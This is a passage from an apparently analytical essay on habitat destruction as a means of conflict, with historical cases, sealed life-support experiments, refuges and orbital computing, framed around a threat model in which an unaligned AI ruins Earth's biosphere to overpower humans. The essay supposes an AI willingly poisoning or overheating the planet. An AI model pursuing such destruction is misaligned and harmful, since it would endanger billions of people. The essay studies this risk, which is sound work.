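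Farmers bore nearly all the rest of the loss. Russo estimated that more than 500 civilians lost crops for every tonne of rice denied to the Viet Cong. A tonne would have fed about four guerrillas for a year. In the interviews that Betts and Denton analysed, 88% of sources said that local people blamed the Americans and the South Vietnamese government for the spraying, compared with 71% for bombing and shelling. A few said that support for the Viet Cong grew afterwards.

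The interviews have limits. Most of the former fighters had held low ranks, and a soldier who gets his rice every day may not know how hard it was to deliver. Some small units in the central highlands did run seriously short of food, probably because of the spraying. But the interviewees' criticism is more believable because they now depended on the South Vietnamese government for their safety and so had a reason to speak well of its programmes.

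A confidential summary, *Effects of Crop Spraying in South Vietnam*, repeated the finding that the programme had no significant effect on the enemy's food. Crop spraying still continued until the beginning of 1971. The communist side won the war in 1975.

An attack on a shared food supply usually hurts armed men last, because they are the last to lose access to food. Poisoned farmland might likewise starve ordinary people long before it slowed the aligned actors' AI systems, factories or soldiers. Aligned actors would spend resources feeding those people, though, whereas the Viet Cong gave farmers some help but mostly passed the shortage on to them.

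### The Mesopotamian marshes

The marshes of southern Iraq lie where the Tigris and the Euphrates meet. The Marsh Arabs, who lived there, caught fish, kept water buffalo and built houses from reeds. The government in Baghdad needed the rivers but did not depend on the marshes. After a failed uprising against Saddam Hussein in 1991, the marshes also sheltered rebels and army deserters, because tanks could not cross them.

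In the early 1990s the government built canals and embankments that diverted the rivers around the marshes, and its troops shelled and burned villages. By 2000, satellite images showed that about 90% of the marshland was gone. Human Rights Watch estimated that about 250,000 people lived in the marshes in 1991 and that as few as 40,000 remained by 2003. Tens of thousands had fled to Iran.

The government said it was reclaiming farmland, and British engineers had proposed draining the area forty years earlier. Dams upstream in Turkey and Syria had also reduced the water flow. But much of the drained land became salt crust and bare earth, which suggests that farming was not the main purpose.

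Draining the marshes did most of what the government seems to have wanted, removing the rebels' cover and scattering the people who might have fed them. But the army had crushed the main uprising before the large canals were finished, and the government fell in 2003 to a foreign army that brought its own food and water. Local people then broke the embankments, and within about two years water had returned to around two fifths of the former marshes, though later droughts dried out parts of them again. Damage of this kind lasts only while someone maintains it, so a destroyer that loses power may also lose what it gained.

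### Oxygen as a waste product

Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to make food from water and carbon dioxide, releasing oxygen as waste. The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago. It then built up over roughly 200 million years. Inside cells, oxygen forms compounds that damage proteins and DNA, and much of the life at the time had evolved without defences against them.

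The evidence that rising oxygen caused a die-off is indirect, though popular accounts often describe it as the first and greatest mass extinction. Single cells rarely leave fossils, and the few that exist don't show whether the organism could tolerate oxygen, so nobody can count the species before and after. Geologists infer the rise of oxygen from rock chemistry, including a pattern in sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with very little oxygen. Researchers infer the die-off from what oxygen does to similar microbes today. Many microbes probably did die, but a change this slow would have given others time to adapt or retreat.

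Descendants of the microbes that could not tolerate oxygen still live in sea mud, swamps, deep rock and the guts of animals, including humans. They are numerous, and some carry out essential chemical processes, but they have lost the sunlit surface. People could similarly survive in shelters but have little influence over what happens outside.

Cyanobacteria probably succeeded because they could use water, not because their oxygen poisoned rivals. Water is nearly everywhere, while many of their competitors needed scarcer materials such as hydrogen sulphide. Oxygen caused problems for cyanobacteria too, because it disables the enzyme that many of them use to take nitrogen from the air. Some species now have to protect that enzyme in special cells. Organisms that hadn't made the oxygen eventually gained the most from it. Burning sugar with oxygen yields roughly 15 times as much usable energy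 as fermenting it, and animals later came to depend on that extra energy.

### The ozone layer, which everyone needed

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of competitors agreeing to stop damage that affected them all. The ozone layer blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. The 1987 protocol limited CFCs, and later amendments banned them almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Countries have cut production of the controlled chemicals by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

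Shared danger was only part of the reason countries cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and it stood to sell the substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch.

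Enforcement worked reasonably well too. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, began to rise after 2012. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again within a few years.

Trade restrictions and payments could influence an AI that didn't care about the ozone layer, provided it needed what its trading partners sold. But governments had a reason to create those measures because their own citizens faced skin cancer and damaged crops. American estimates at the time put the value of the lives saved so far above the cost of cutting CFCs that the United States would have benefited even if no other country had joined. An AI without citizens or crops would count almost none of that benefit. Ultraviolet light ages plastics and solar panels, but tougher materials would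 probably solve that problem.

A separate treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, covers deliberate attacks. It bars member states from making hostile use of techniques that alter natural processes with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects.

### Destroyers who still needed to eat

The people who destroyed habitats in these cases still needed air, water and food. The settlers had pasture for cattle, American pilots ate food from unsprayed fields, and the Iraqi government kept the river water it had diverted from the marshes. They could ruin one habitat because they lived on another. This kept the destruction local and left the victims somewhere to go or someone to buy food from. A machine industry that needed no living habitat would not have this reason to stop, and damage to the whole planet would leave people no undamaged region to flee to. In that respect, the danger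 is probably greater than these cases suggest.

In all three human conflicts, however, the side that destroyed the environment was already much stronger. Christiano expects that the majority could simply stop a minority, and such a majority is more like the United States or Saddam's army than like the people they attacked. For habitat asymmetry to change who wins, a weaker party would have to overtake a stronger one by ruining the stronger party's surroundings, which did not happen in any of the three conflicts.

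Weaker sides in wars have destroyed environments, but usually their own. In June 1938, Chinese Nationalist troops broke the dykes of the Yellow River to slow the invading Japanese army. The flood delayed the Japanese for some months. By most estimates, the flood and the hunger and disease that followed killed at least 400,000 Chinese people. The Nationalists were desperate enough to accept such losses for a delay. An unaligned AI that could run without people would have no population of its own to lose, so it might consider such a step long before it was desperate.

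## Experiments in living sealed off from the biosphere

People with no undamaged region to flee to would need closed life support. Engineers have been testing it since the 1960s, mostly with the Moon and Mars in mind, and volunteers have lived in sealed systems for up to two years at a time.

### One person's daily needs

The National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, gives a daily budget for one person that totals 31 kg, most of it water for washing.

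| | In, kg per day | Out, kg per day |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 0.83 (oxygen) | 1.00 (carbon dioxide) |
| Dry food | 0.62 | 0.11 (solids in urine, faeces and sweat) |
| Water in food and drink | 3.55 | 3.91 (urine, faeces, breath, sweat, cooking steam) |
| Water for washing, laundry and flushing | 26.0 | 26.0 |

More water comes out of the body than goes in because the body makes some by burning food. For a carbohydrate, written here as CH₂O, the reaction is

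CH₂O + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O.

Photosynthesis reverses respiration, so a garden that grows all of a person's food also makes roughly all of that person's oxygen and removes the carbon dioxide they exhale. Machines can manage the air without plants, but then the food has to come from stored supplies.

### What 98% closure leaves out

Closure is the share of material that a system recycles:

closure = 1 − (mass brought in from outside) ÷ (mass people use).

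At 98% closure, someone who uses 31 kg a day still needs 0.62 kg from outside each day, or 226 kg a year. A sealed town of 10,000 people would need more than 2,200 tonnes a year.

By coincidence, 0.62 kg is also the whole dry food ration. A shelter that recycled all its water and oxygen but grew nothing would count as 98% closed, yet its people would starve once the stored food ran out. Excluding washing water lowers the same shelter's figure to 88%. Closure figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, and they usually leave out spare parts.

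### The space station

The International Space Station recycles water and air with machinery. Dehumidifiers collect moisture from the crew's breath and sweat, and a still recovers water from urine. The still leaves a brine, and for years the water in it was wasted. A newer unit blows warm, dry air over the brine and collects the vapour. This has raised total water recovery from between 93 and 94% to 98%, according to NASA.

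A few percentage points in the recovery rate make a big difference because the losses compound. If a system recovers a fraction *c* of its water on each pass, *c*ⁿ of the original supply remains after *n* passes. Half the water is gone after about 10 passes at 93.5% recovery, and after about 34 at 98%.

The brine unit needs its own supplies. In August 2023 a leak alarm stopped it, and the crew found a corroded sensor but no leak. *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* reports that the manufacturer then worked with NASA to send up a spare. By May 2024 the unit had recovered an estimated 741 kg of water, six times the combined mass of the hardware and the bags and filters it uses up. That makes it worthwhile for a space agency, but a shelter with no outside industry would have to make the bags, filters and sensors itself.

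Some of the recovered water goes to make oxygen by electrolysis, as *Status of ISS Water Management and Recovery* describes. The leftover hydrogen can react with the carbon dioxide people breathe out:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O.

The station vents the methane, and half the hydrogen leaves with it, so the process returns at most half of the water that electrolysis used. Nearly all the food comes from Earth.

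### BIOS-3

Soviet scientists tried to grow the food as well. In 1972 they finished BIOS-3, an underground steel chamber of 315 cubic metres for up to three people, in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It began with algae tanks and two rooms for growing wheat and vegetables, and the scientists later replaced the algae with a third growing room. *Closed Life Support Systems*, by a laboratory head at the institute that runs BIOS-3, says crews of two or three living there for three to six months got all their air and water and more than half their food from the system.

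The crews brought in dried meat for the rest, and mostly dried and stored their own waste. Xenon lamps lit the crops, and the facility drew about 400 kilowatts from a nearby hydroelectric plant, or more than 130 kilowatts per person. Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky (1997), in *Bios-3 Siberian Experiments in Bioregenerative Life Support*, concluded that the experiments had shown it was feasible to keep people alive in a small, "essentially closed" system. Gitelson and Lisovsky worked at the institute, so the assessment isn't independent, but the basic result seems sound.

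### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a privately funded glasshouse in Arizona, was hundreds of times larger. Eight people entered it on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years. Its 1.27 hectares under glass contained a farm, a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh and a small artificial ocean. Sunlight fed the plants, while an energy centre outside supplied electricity and hot and cold water.

Oxygen in Biosphere 2 began to fall soon after the doors closed, going from 20.9% of the air to 14.4% in about 475 days (Dempster, 2008, *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*). At the site's altitude, that is like living at about 4,000 metres. In January 1993 the managers had oxygen pumped in from outside.

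The main cause of the oxygen loss was the soil. The builders had made it rich in organic matter, which microbes broke down, using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the process. Normally the carbon dioxide would have built up and made the problem obvious. But the calcium hydroxide in bare concrete reacts with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate, and much of the missing oxygen ended up in the walls this way.

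With 200,000 cubic metres of air, the fall implies a loss of at least 15 tonnes of oxygen. Eight people would have consumed only about 3 tonnes in that time. The designers had planned for the people and the plants, but a side reaction in the building material upset the balance.

The crew also went hungry. They grew about 80% of what they ate and lost a lot of weight in the first year. Most of the vertebrate species died out, as did all the insects brought in to pollinate plants. Ants and cockroaches flourished. A second crew of seven entered in March 1994 and stayed about six months.

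### Lunar Palace 1

The best closure figures come from Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing with about 500 cubic metres of air. Its first long test, in 2014, lasted 105 days, with three people and 69 square metres of crops. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* notes that the plants could balance the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but could not absorb all of it from three men. The system therefore had very little spare capacity for larger crew members.

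The designers enlarged the growing area to 120 square metres for a 370-day test in 2017 and 2018. Two groups of four took turns, staying 60, 200 and 110 days. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system recycled all the oxygen and water the crew used and 98.2% of all essential materials. Supplies from outside included seeds, toilet paper and cleaning materials, according to Superinteressante's *Tripulação de base lunar simulada produziu comida e oxigênio por 200 dias*. If the 98.2% figure covers the roughly 20 kg of water, oxygen and dry food that each person used daily, the unrecycled 1.8% comes to about 130 kg per person per year.

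Plants and mealworms supplied 73% of the food by dry weight, and the rest was imported. The crew needed oxygen to burn the imported food, but no plant inside had made that oxygen. The air still balanced, partly because the fermenter broke down only 67% of the straw and other solids, and the waste that didn't rot used no oxygen. The balance therefore depended partly on the crew bringing in food and setting waste aside. A system with no imports would have to return the nutrients in that waste to the crops.

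Carbon dioxide fluctuated, averaging 1,241 parts per million, about three times the outdoor level, and peaking at 4,131. One long rise followed a change of crew, because the second group breathed out about 10% more carbon dioxide. Above 3,000 parts per million, the gas slowed the plants' growth, which let the level rise further. The operators lowered it by changing the hours of light on the soybeans and the rate of fermentation.

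In the last month they also deliberately cut the power three times, for up to four hours. Carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour and returned to normal within a day. At that rate, it would take about 15 hours to rise from 600 to 5,000 parts per million, a level that stunts the crops, and several days to reach a level that endangers the crew. The lab had earlier lost power unexpectedly three times, the chief designer, Liu Hong, told Chinese media, according to the South China Morning Post.

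| System | People at a time | Duration | Air per person | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 | Up to 3 | Up to 6 months | 105 m³ | About half |
| Biosphere 2 (1991–93) | 8 | 2 years | 25,000 m³ | About 80% |
| Lunar Palace 1 (2017–18) | 4 | 370 days, in three shifts | 125 m³ | 73% |
| Space station | Usually 7 | Since 2000, with resupply | About 140 m³ | Almost none |

The less air a sealed habitat holds per person, the sooner an imbalance becomes dangerous. Oxygen in Biosphere 2 took more than a year to fall to a dangerous level, while a similar imbalance per person in a chamber the size of BIOS-3 would become dangerous in days.

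### Newer work

China has done most of the recent work with sealed crews. Besides the Beijing tests, four people spent 180 days in linked cabins and greenhouses in Shenzhen in 2016, growing 25 kinds of plants. They were supposed to take multivitamins but later admitted they hadn't, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*.

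NASA ran four closed-chamber tests between 1995 and 1997, with up to four people and lasting up to 91 days. Packham, who commanded the longest, describes them in *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project*. NASA then planned a larger complex called BIO-Plex, but it dropped the programme after 2004 and demolished the facility. In *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025) regard this as a serious mistake, though they are also arguing for new American spending. Still, China's current lead in this field is hard to dispute.

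The European Space Agency's MELiSSA programme, which began in 1989, divides an ecosystem into five compartments, as *Integrating resource utilization and bioregenerative life support systems for sustainable space exploration* explains. Heat-loving bacteria first liquefy the waste, a second group consumes the resulting fatty acids, and a third converts ammonia into nitrate, which plants can use. Algae and crops then make food and oxygen for the crew. Separating the steps makes each easier to control than a tonne of soil and might prevent a surprise like the one in Arizona, but the programme has never come close to testing a closed system with people.

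The 370-day test was still the record when Beihang University described the project in February 2026. No private project seems to have matched Biosphere 2 either. On China's space station, physical and chemical machinery does most of the recycling and plants supplement it, according to Qazinform's *China grows 14 plant species aboard space station*. Wheat there has completed a full growing cycle, and a second crop from its seeds was nearly ready to harvest in September 2026. Global Times' *China's space station marks new ‘harvest season’* (2026) reports that researchers are also trying to grow two generations of rice. These trials are small, but they matter because an independent shelter would have to produce its own seeds.

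### Longer stays and larger populations

No child has been born or raised in a closed system. No crew that grew its own food has had more than eight people, and every crew relied on outside factories for lamps, pumps, sensors and medicine. Dempster argues that people should trust their lives to such a system only after tests lasting years or even decades have checked for slow build-ups of gas, crop disease and the loss of essential species.

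The tests in Russia, China and the United States total roughly six years of sealed operation. Nobody died, but the record is too short to say much about reliability. Even if such systems had a fatal failure once every two years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of going six years without one. In Biosphere 2, the oxygen might have fallen to a deadly level if people outside had not intervened.

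Nuclear submarines carry more than a hundred people under water for two or three months, making oxygen from seawater and dumping carbon dioxide overboard. Their crews eat stored food, but submarines show that machinery can keep the air breathable for a much larger group than any of the habitat experiments included.

A shelter on a ruined Earth would also have an easier task than a base on the Moon. Industry can't use up much of the oxygen, so the shelter could filter outdoor air instead of recycling its own. It could also purify dirty water and mine metals nearby. It would need to be fully sealed only if filters couldn't make the outdoor air safe to breathe.

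### How many people would be enough?

Published estimates of the smallest population that could survive on its own range from dozens to tens of thousands. Part of the difference comes from genetics. In an isolated group, the share of the original genetic variation that remains after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/(2*N*))ᵗ,

where *N* is the effective population, roughly the number of people who would have children if everyone had an equal chance. With *N* = 50, a group loses 1% of its variation per generation. It keeps 96% after a century, or four generations, but only 67% after a thousand years. With *N* = 500 it still keeps 96% after a thousand years. Conservation biologists have used 50 and 500 as rules of thumb since the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed them in 1980, though some now recommend doubling both.

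Two studies disagree widely on how many people a multigenerational starship would need to carry. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) recommends between 14,000 and 44,000 for a voyage of about 150 years. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space journey towards Proxima Centauri b* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) finds that 98 are enough for 6,300 years. The second number is smaller, despite the longer voyage, because it assumes strict rules about who may have children with whom. Smith assumes that people choose their own partners, and recommends a larger population so that enough remain after a disaster.

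Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated that a Mars settlement cut off from Earth would need at least 110 people to have enough working hours for every essential job. That number depends heavily on how much equipment the settlers can make and how well they share the work. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) put the minimum at 22, but its simulated settlers received regular supplies from Earth.

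For a shelter that has to last decades, genetics is probably a smaller problem than labor, and stored sperm and embryos would reduce the genetic problem further. A hundred people couldn't run a chip factory or a drug industry by hand. If aligned actors had self-sufficient machines of their own, those machines could do most of that work, and the shelter might need only enough people to stay healthy and raise children. Without such machines, Salotti's figure of 110 people looks very optimistic.

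### A leak when the outside is poisonous

Biosphere 2 lost less than 10% of its air a year to leaks. It had about 80 km of caulked joints and 16 km of welds, and their flaws together were equivalent to one hole 19 mm across. Two expandable chambers, called lungs, kept the pressure inside almost equal to that outside, so little air moved through the holes. Flow through a small hole grows with the square root of the pressure difference. If the lungs had failed and the difference had grown a hundredfold, air would have leaked about ten times as fast.

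A leakier seal would have made the crew in Arizona safer. Dempster calculated that if 1% of the air had leaked each day, fresh air would have masked the fall in oxygen. At the average rate of oxygen loss, oxygen would have settled near 19.5%, and the crew would hardly have noticed the change.

With poison outside, the same leak is a threat. Dempster's equation for a leaking enclosure, starting from clean air, becomes

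*C* = *C*ₐ(1 − e^(−*rt*)),

where *C* is the concentration of poison indoors, *C*ₐ the concentration outdoors, *r* the fraction of the air exchanged per unit of time, and *t* the time elapsed. Suppose the outdoor air contains 100 times the safe level. At Biosphere 2's leak rate, the indoor air becomes unsafe after about 37 days. At 10% a day, the upper figure for a plant-growth chamber that NASA used, it takes less than two and a half hours.

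Filters can prevent this if they remove the poison faster than it enters. To keep the indoor level at a hundredth of the outdoor one, they have to clean the whole volume of air about 99 times in the time it takes leaks to replace it once. In a structure as tight as Biosphere 2, that means about ten times a year, which is easy. In the leaky chamber, it means ten times a day, and a power cut of a few hours could be fatal.

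A living hazard is worse, because the equation holds only if whatever leaks in doesn't multiply. If a few mirror bacteria got through a filter and could grow on the crops or in people, their number indoors would no longer depend on the size of the leak.

People in a poisoned world would also lose the remedies that ended the earlier emergencies. The managers of Biosphere 2 could truck in oxygen, the Beijing crew could walk out through the airlock, and astronauts keep a capsule docked to take them home. People sealed off from a poisoned world would need a second shelter within reach, with spare room and an airtight way to get there. Robots working for them could at least repair the outside of the seal, since robots don't need breathable air.

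## Whether shelters, industry in space or environmental repair could compensate

The largest crew to grow its own food in a sealed habitat had eight people. Earth has about eight billion, so aligned actors who wanted to keep everyone alive in shelters after the loss of the biosphere would have to support a billion times as many. They could also move factories into space to prevent the damage, repair the environment as fast as industry harms it, or preserve people in a form that doesn't need air.

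### Growing food under lamps

Food is probably the largest energy cost of a sealed shelter. A person eats 2,500 kilocalories a day, which is a steady 120 W. Good LED lamps turn a little over half of their electricity into light that plants can use, crops under lamps turn perhaps 3 to 4% of that light into plant matter, and people can eat about half of the plant. Together these steps give an overall efficiency of roughly 1%, so each person needs

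120 W ÷ 0.01 = 12 kW

of electricity, day and night. Eight billion people need 96 TW, or about 100 TW. That is five times the energy humanity now uses for everything, and nearly thirty times the electricity it generates. BIOS-3 drew more than ten times as much power per person for only part of its food, though its xenon lamps were far less efficient.

At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $10,500 per person per year. The plants also need room. Lunar Palace 1 grew 73% of the food for four people on 120 square metres, which implies about 41 square metres per person for a full diet. Feeding everyone on Earth would take about 330,000 square kilometres of growing trays, a little more than the area of Poland, although builders could stack them. If each square metre of trays, lamps and sealed building cost $1,000, which is only a guess, the total would be about three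 years of world economic output.

Indoor farms struggle to sell even salad at today's prices. Emerging Europe's *Growing underground* reports that growing lettuce in stacks under LEDs can cost 100 times more per acre than growing it in a field. By one count, 14 such firms went out of business in 2025.

The burden shrinks quickly as industry grows:

| World power supply | Doublings from today | Share needed to feed everyone under lamps |
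|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today) | 0 | 500% |
| 100 TW | 2.3 | 100% |
| 660 TW (3 K ceiling, counting feedbacks and today's greenhouse gases) | 5.0 | 15% |
| 2,000 TW (counting feedbacks only) | 6.6 | 5% |
| 5,100 TW (simple formula) | 8.0 | 2% |

Waste heat can't become dangerous before there is enough industry to produce it, and that industry could also build shelters. If aligned actors own only half of the world's industry, the burden takes up twice as large a share of what they own, but they could probably still feed everyone indoors by the time industry alone could overheat the planet. Five doublings of industry take five to ten years at one to two years per doubling.

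A poison or a living hazard could arrive at any time. If it came today and all the world's electricity went to lamps for growing crops, the harvest could feed about 290 million people, or fewer than one in twenty-five. The world's grain stocks, roughly 900 million tonnes, would feed eight billion people for about six months. Whether everyone could be sheltered therefore depends on when the hazard arrives.

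Other ways of making food need less power. *Food without sun* examines two foods that people could eat if a disaster blocked sunlight, sugar made from cellulose (the main material in wood) and bacteria grown on natural gas. It estimates that without such foods, only about 10% of people would survive a five-year winter and the price of dry food would rise to about $100 a kilogram. Both methods use up stocks of wood or gas, so they suit a disaster of a few years better than a permanent one. Bacteria can also live on hydrogen made with electricity. If the whole process were 10% efficient, feeding eight billion people this way would take 10 TW, or half of the world's current energy use.

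If the air is dirty but the sky is clear, greenhouses with filtered air don't need lamps. Sunlight averages about 200 W/m² on farmland. Crops that turned half a percent of it into food would yield 1 W/m² of food energy, so each person would need 120 square metres of greenhouse. Feeding everyone would take nearly a million square kilometres, more than seventy times the area of today's greenhouses.

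### Refuges for a few

Most research on refuges considers the smaller goal of keeping alive a group of people who could rebuild civilisation. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, Beckstead (2015) argued that a purpose-built refuge would make that difference only if a catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could help civilisation recover when people outside could not. He found few catastrophes that meet these conditions, because most would either leave so many survivors that the refuge would hardly matter or destroy the refuge as well.

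Several existing places already serve as refuges, though only for limited periods. These are Beckstead's figures, mostly from between 2010 and 2014:

| Refuge | People it could hold | Supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | About 8.6 million | 4.5 months of food |
| Private shelters by Radius Engineering | About 10,000 | 6 months to 5 years, according to the maker |
| Private shelters planned by Vivos | 6,000 | 1 year of food |
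| US nuclear submarines | More than 100 on each of 59 boats | Over 90 days under water |

Switzerland shows that a rich country can build enough bunker space for every resident over several decades. But the bunkers don't produce food, and their designers planned for temporary stays.

Beckstead lists runaway AI among the disasters that refuges can't help with, because a powerful hostile force could easily destroy any survivors. He also thinks refuges would help little against very long-lasting environmental damage. His point about runaway AI still holds if survivors have self-sufficient machines, but his point about environmental damage becomes less convincing, because the survivors could stay inside permanently instead of waiting for farmland to recover.

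Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more hopeful about refuges. Their ideal refuge is "surface-independent", meaning completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. They also recommend secrecy, permanent residents and making food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing plants. To reduce the high cost of refuges in space, they suggest adding them to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

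Baum and colleagues also warn that an underground refuge can overheat. A town of 10,000 people who ate food grown under lamps would produce 120 megawatts of heat, about as much as a large data centre. They suggest ice as one place to put waste heat, but that much heat would melt about 31,000 tonnes of it a day. The heat would also make the refuge hard to hide, because infrared satellites could spot warm ground or a warm river. A secret refuge would have to be small or get its food some other way.

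A refuge can be a submarine or a whole region as well as a bunker. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* mentions converted nuclear submarines as one of the most cost-effective options. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* looks at China and Western Australia, which kept COVID-19 mostly out for much of the pandemic's first two years. Both had a strong motive to keep the virus out, but China later struggled to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to reopen its borders. Border controls can slow a disease carried by people but can't keep out hot or poisoned air.

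The Boulby laboratory in England hosts a trial of growing food a kilometre underground, according to Emerging Europe. The surrounding rock keeps the temperature steady without heating, but a farm there still needs lamps.

### Moving factories and keeping Earth

Aligned actors might not need shelters if they could put most new industry in space. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W of it, or one part in 2.2 billion. An industry that had reached 5,100 TW on Earth could double another 36 times before it used all of the Sun's output. An AI willing to ruin the Earth would gain at most six doublings by staying here.

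Factories in space don't warm the Earth's surface, and machines could run them for either side. Aligned actors could therefore keep Earth as a home and compete in space on nearly equal terms, while giving up only a tiny fraction of the available sunlight. They would give up a larger share of the material, because Earth contains about half of all the rock and metal in the four inner planets. One of Carlsmith's "locusts" would therefore eventually want to take Earth apart, but it would probably start with asteroids and moons, which have much weaker gravity.

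Industry in space favors whoever starts first. Suppose two groups' industry in space doubles every year, and one group starts three years before the other. The early group's industry stays eight times as large for as long as both keep doubling. The early group might also shoot down its rival's launches or occupy the best sites on the Moon. Aligned actors who stopped growing on Earth to respect the heat ceiling could lose this race unless they had already started building in space.

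Launching the industry piece by piece from Earth would take too long. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a plausible figure for computers in orbit, equipment that used 5,100 TW would weigh about 200 billion tonnes. Launching a million tonnes a year would take 200,000 years, so factories in space would have to mine their own material and build more factories. In 1980 a NASA summer study sketched a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would copy itself in about a year. If such a factory worked, it and its copies would weigh about 200 billion tonnes after 31 doublings.

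If a hundred tonnes of cargo is enough to start industry in space, an early lead on Earth matters less, because a group with 1% of the world's industry could send it as easily as a group with 99%. To prevent that, the larger group would have to stop the launch or shoot down the cargo. But nobody knows how to build a hundred-tonne factory that can make its own chips. If the first shipment has to be a million tonnes, the leader on Earth has a much bigger advantage.

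### Orbital data centres in late 2026

Companies have started trying to put AI computers in orbit, although they expect Earth to supply every part. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project called Starmind. Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it, partly over the risk of collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX's Elon Musk hopes to start launching in the third quarter of 2027, and the company must launch at least 100,000 by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, has applied to launch 51,600 of its own.

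Each Starmind satellite would use 175 kW on average, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. A million of them would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the combined average draw of all data centres on Earth in 2025 but less than 1% of humanity's energy use. The satellites' total power use would have to double nearly 15 times to reach 5,100 TW.

Cooling looks difficult but possible. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A radiator with area *A* at absolute temperature *T* gives off

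*P* = *A*σ*T*⁴,

where σ is the same constant as in the Earth's energy balance. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes 110 square metres of double-sided radiators on each satellite. If that area counts only one side, the radiators would have to run at about 71 °C to shed 175 kW, and at 103 °C to shed the peak load of 250 kW. Real radiators are less efficient than the formula assumes, so they would have to be hotter still. In December 2026, Nvidia announced a version of its Vera Rubin AI computers that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reports.

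The hardware flown so far is small. Google launched a prototype for its Suncatcher project on 1 October 2026 and, at the end of the month, received the first answer computed in orbit by one of its data-centre AI chips. The satellite has four chips and up to 1 kW of power, but it can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Google plans to launch a linked pair of satellites in 2027.

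The cost of data centres in orbit depends mainly on launch prices and weight. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated that one megawatt of computing needs about 5,600 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. The whole spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, it could compete with data centres on the ground only if building and launching it together cost between $250 and $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 now costs about $3,400 per kilogram.

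Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology is less worried about launch costs. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), he estimates that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, compared with $35 to 60 billion for building a data centre of that size on the ground. He assumes a future launch price of $200 per kilogram and, following Musk, only 10 kg per kilowatt. With Turyshev's 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch would cost $8 billion at the same price and about $135 billion at today's price.

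Van Berkel's main objection is that satellites can exchange far less data than racks of chips on the ground. Training a large AI model requires thousands of racks to exchange data constantly. If half of *N* racks on the ground send data to the other half, their cables can carry ½*NWB*, where *W* is the number of links per rack and *B* is the capacity of one link. Satellites flying in a cube-shaped formation, with laser links to six neighbours each, can carry only about *N*^(2/3)*B*. For 8,000 racks or satellites, that is 400*B* in space and 4,000*B* on the ground, even with only one link per rack. He concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete with training them on the ground.

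Google estimates that orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices, now $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. Google's researchers think SpaceX would have to fly its new Starship rocket 1,800 times to learn enough to cut costs that far. SpaceX told investors that its plans for computing and industry off Earth "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX expects.

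For now, orbital computing depends on industry on Earth, because every replacement part has to be launched by a rocket that could fail. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a Vulcan rocket failure on 15 November 2026 destroyed 40 satellites and might keep Vulcan rockets grounded for months.

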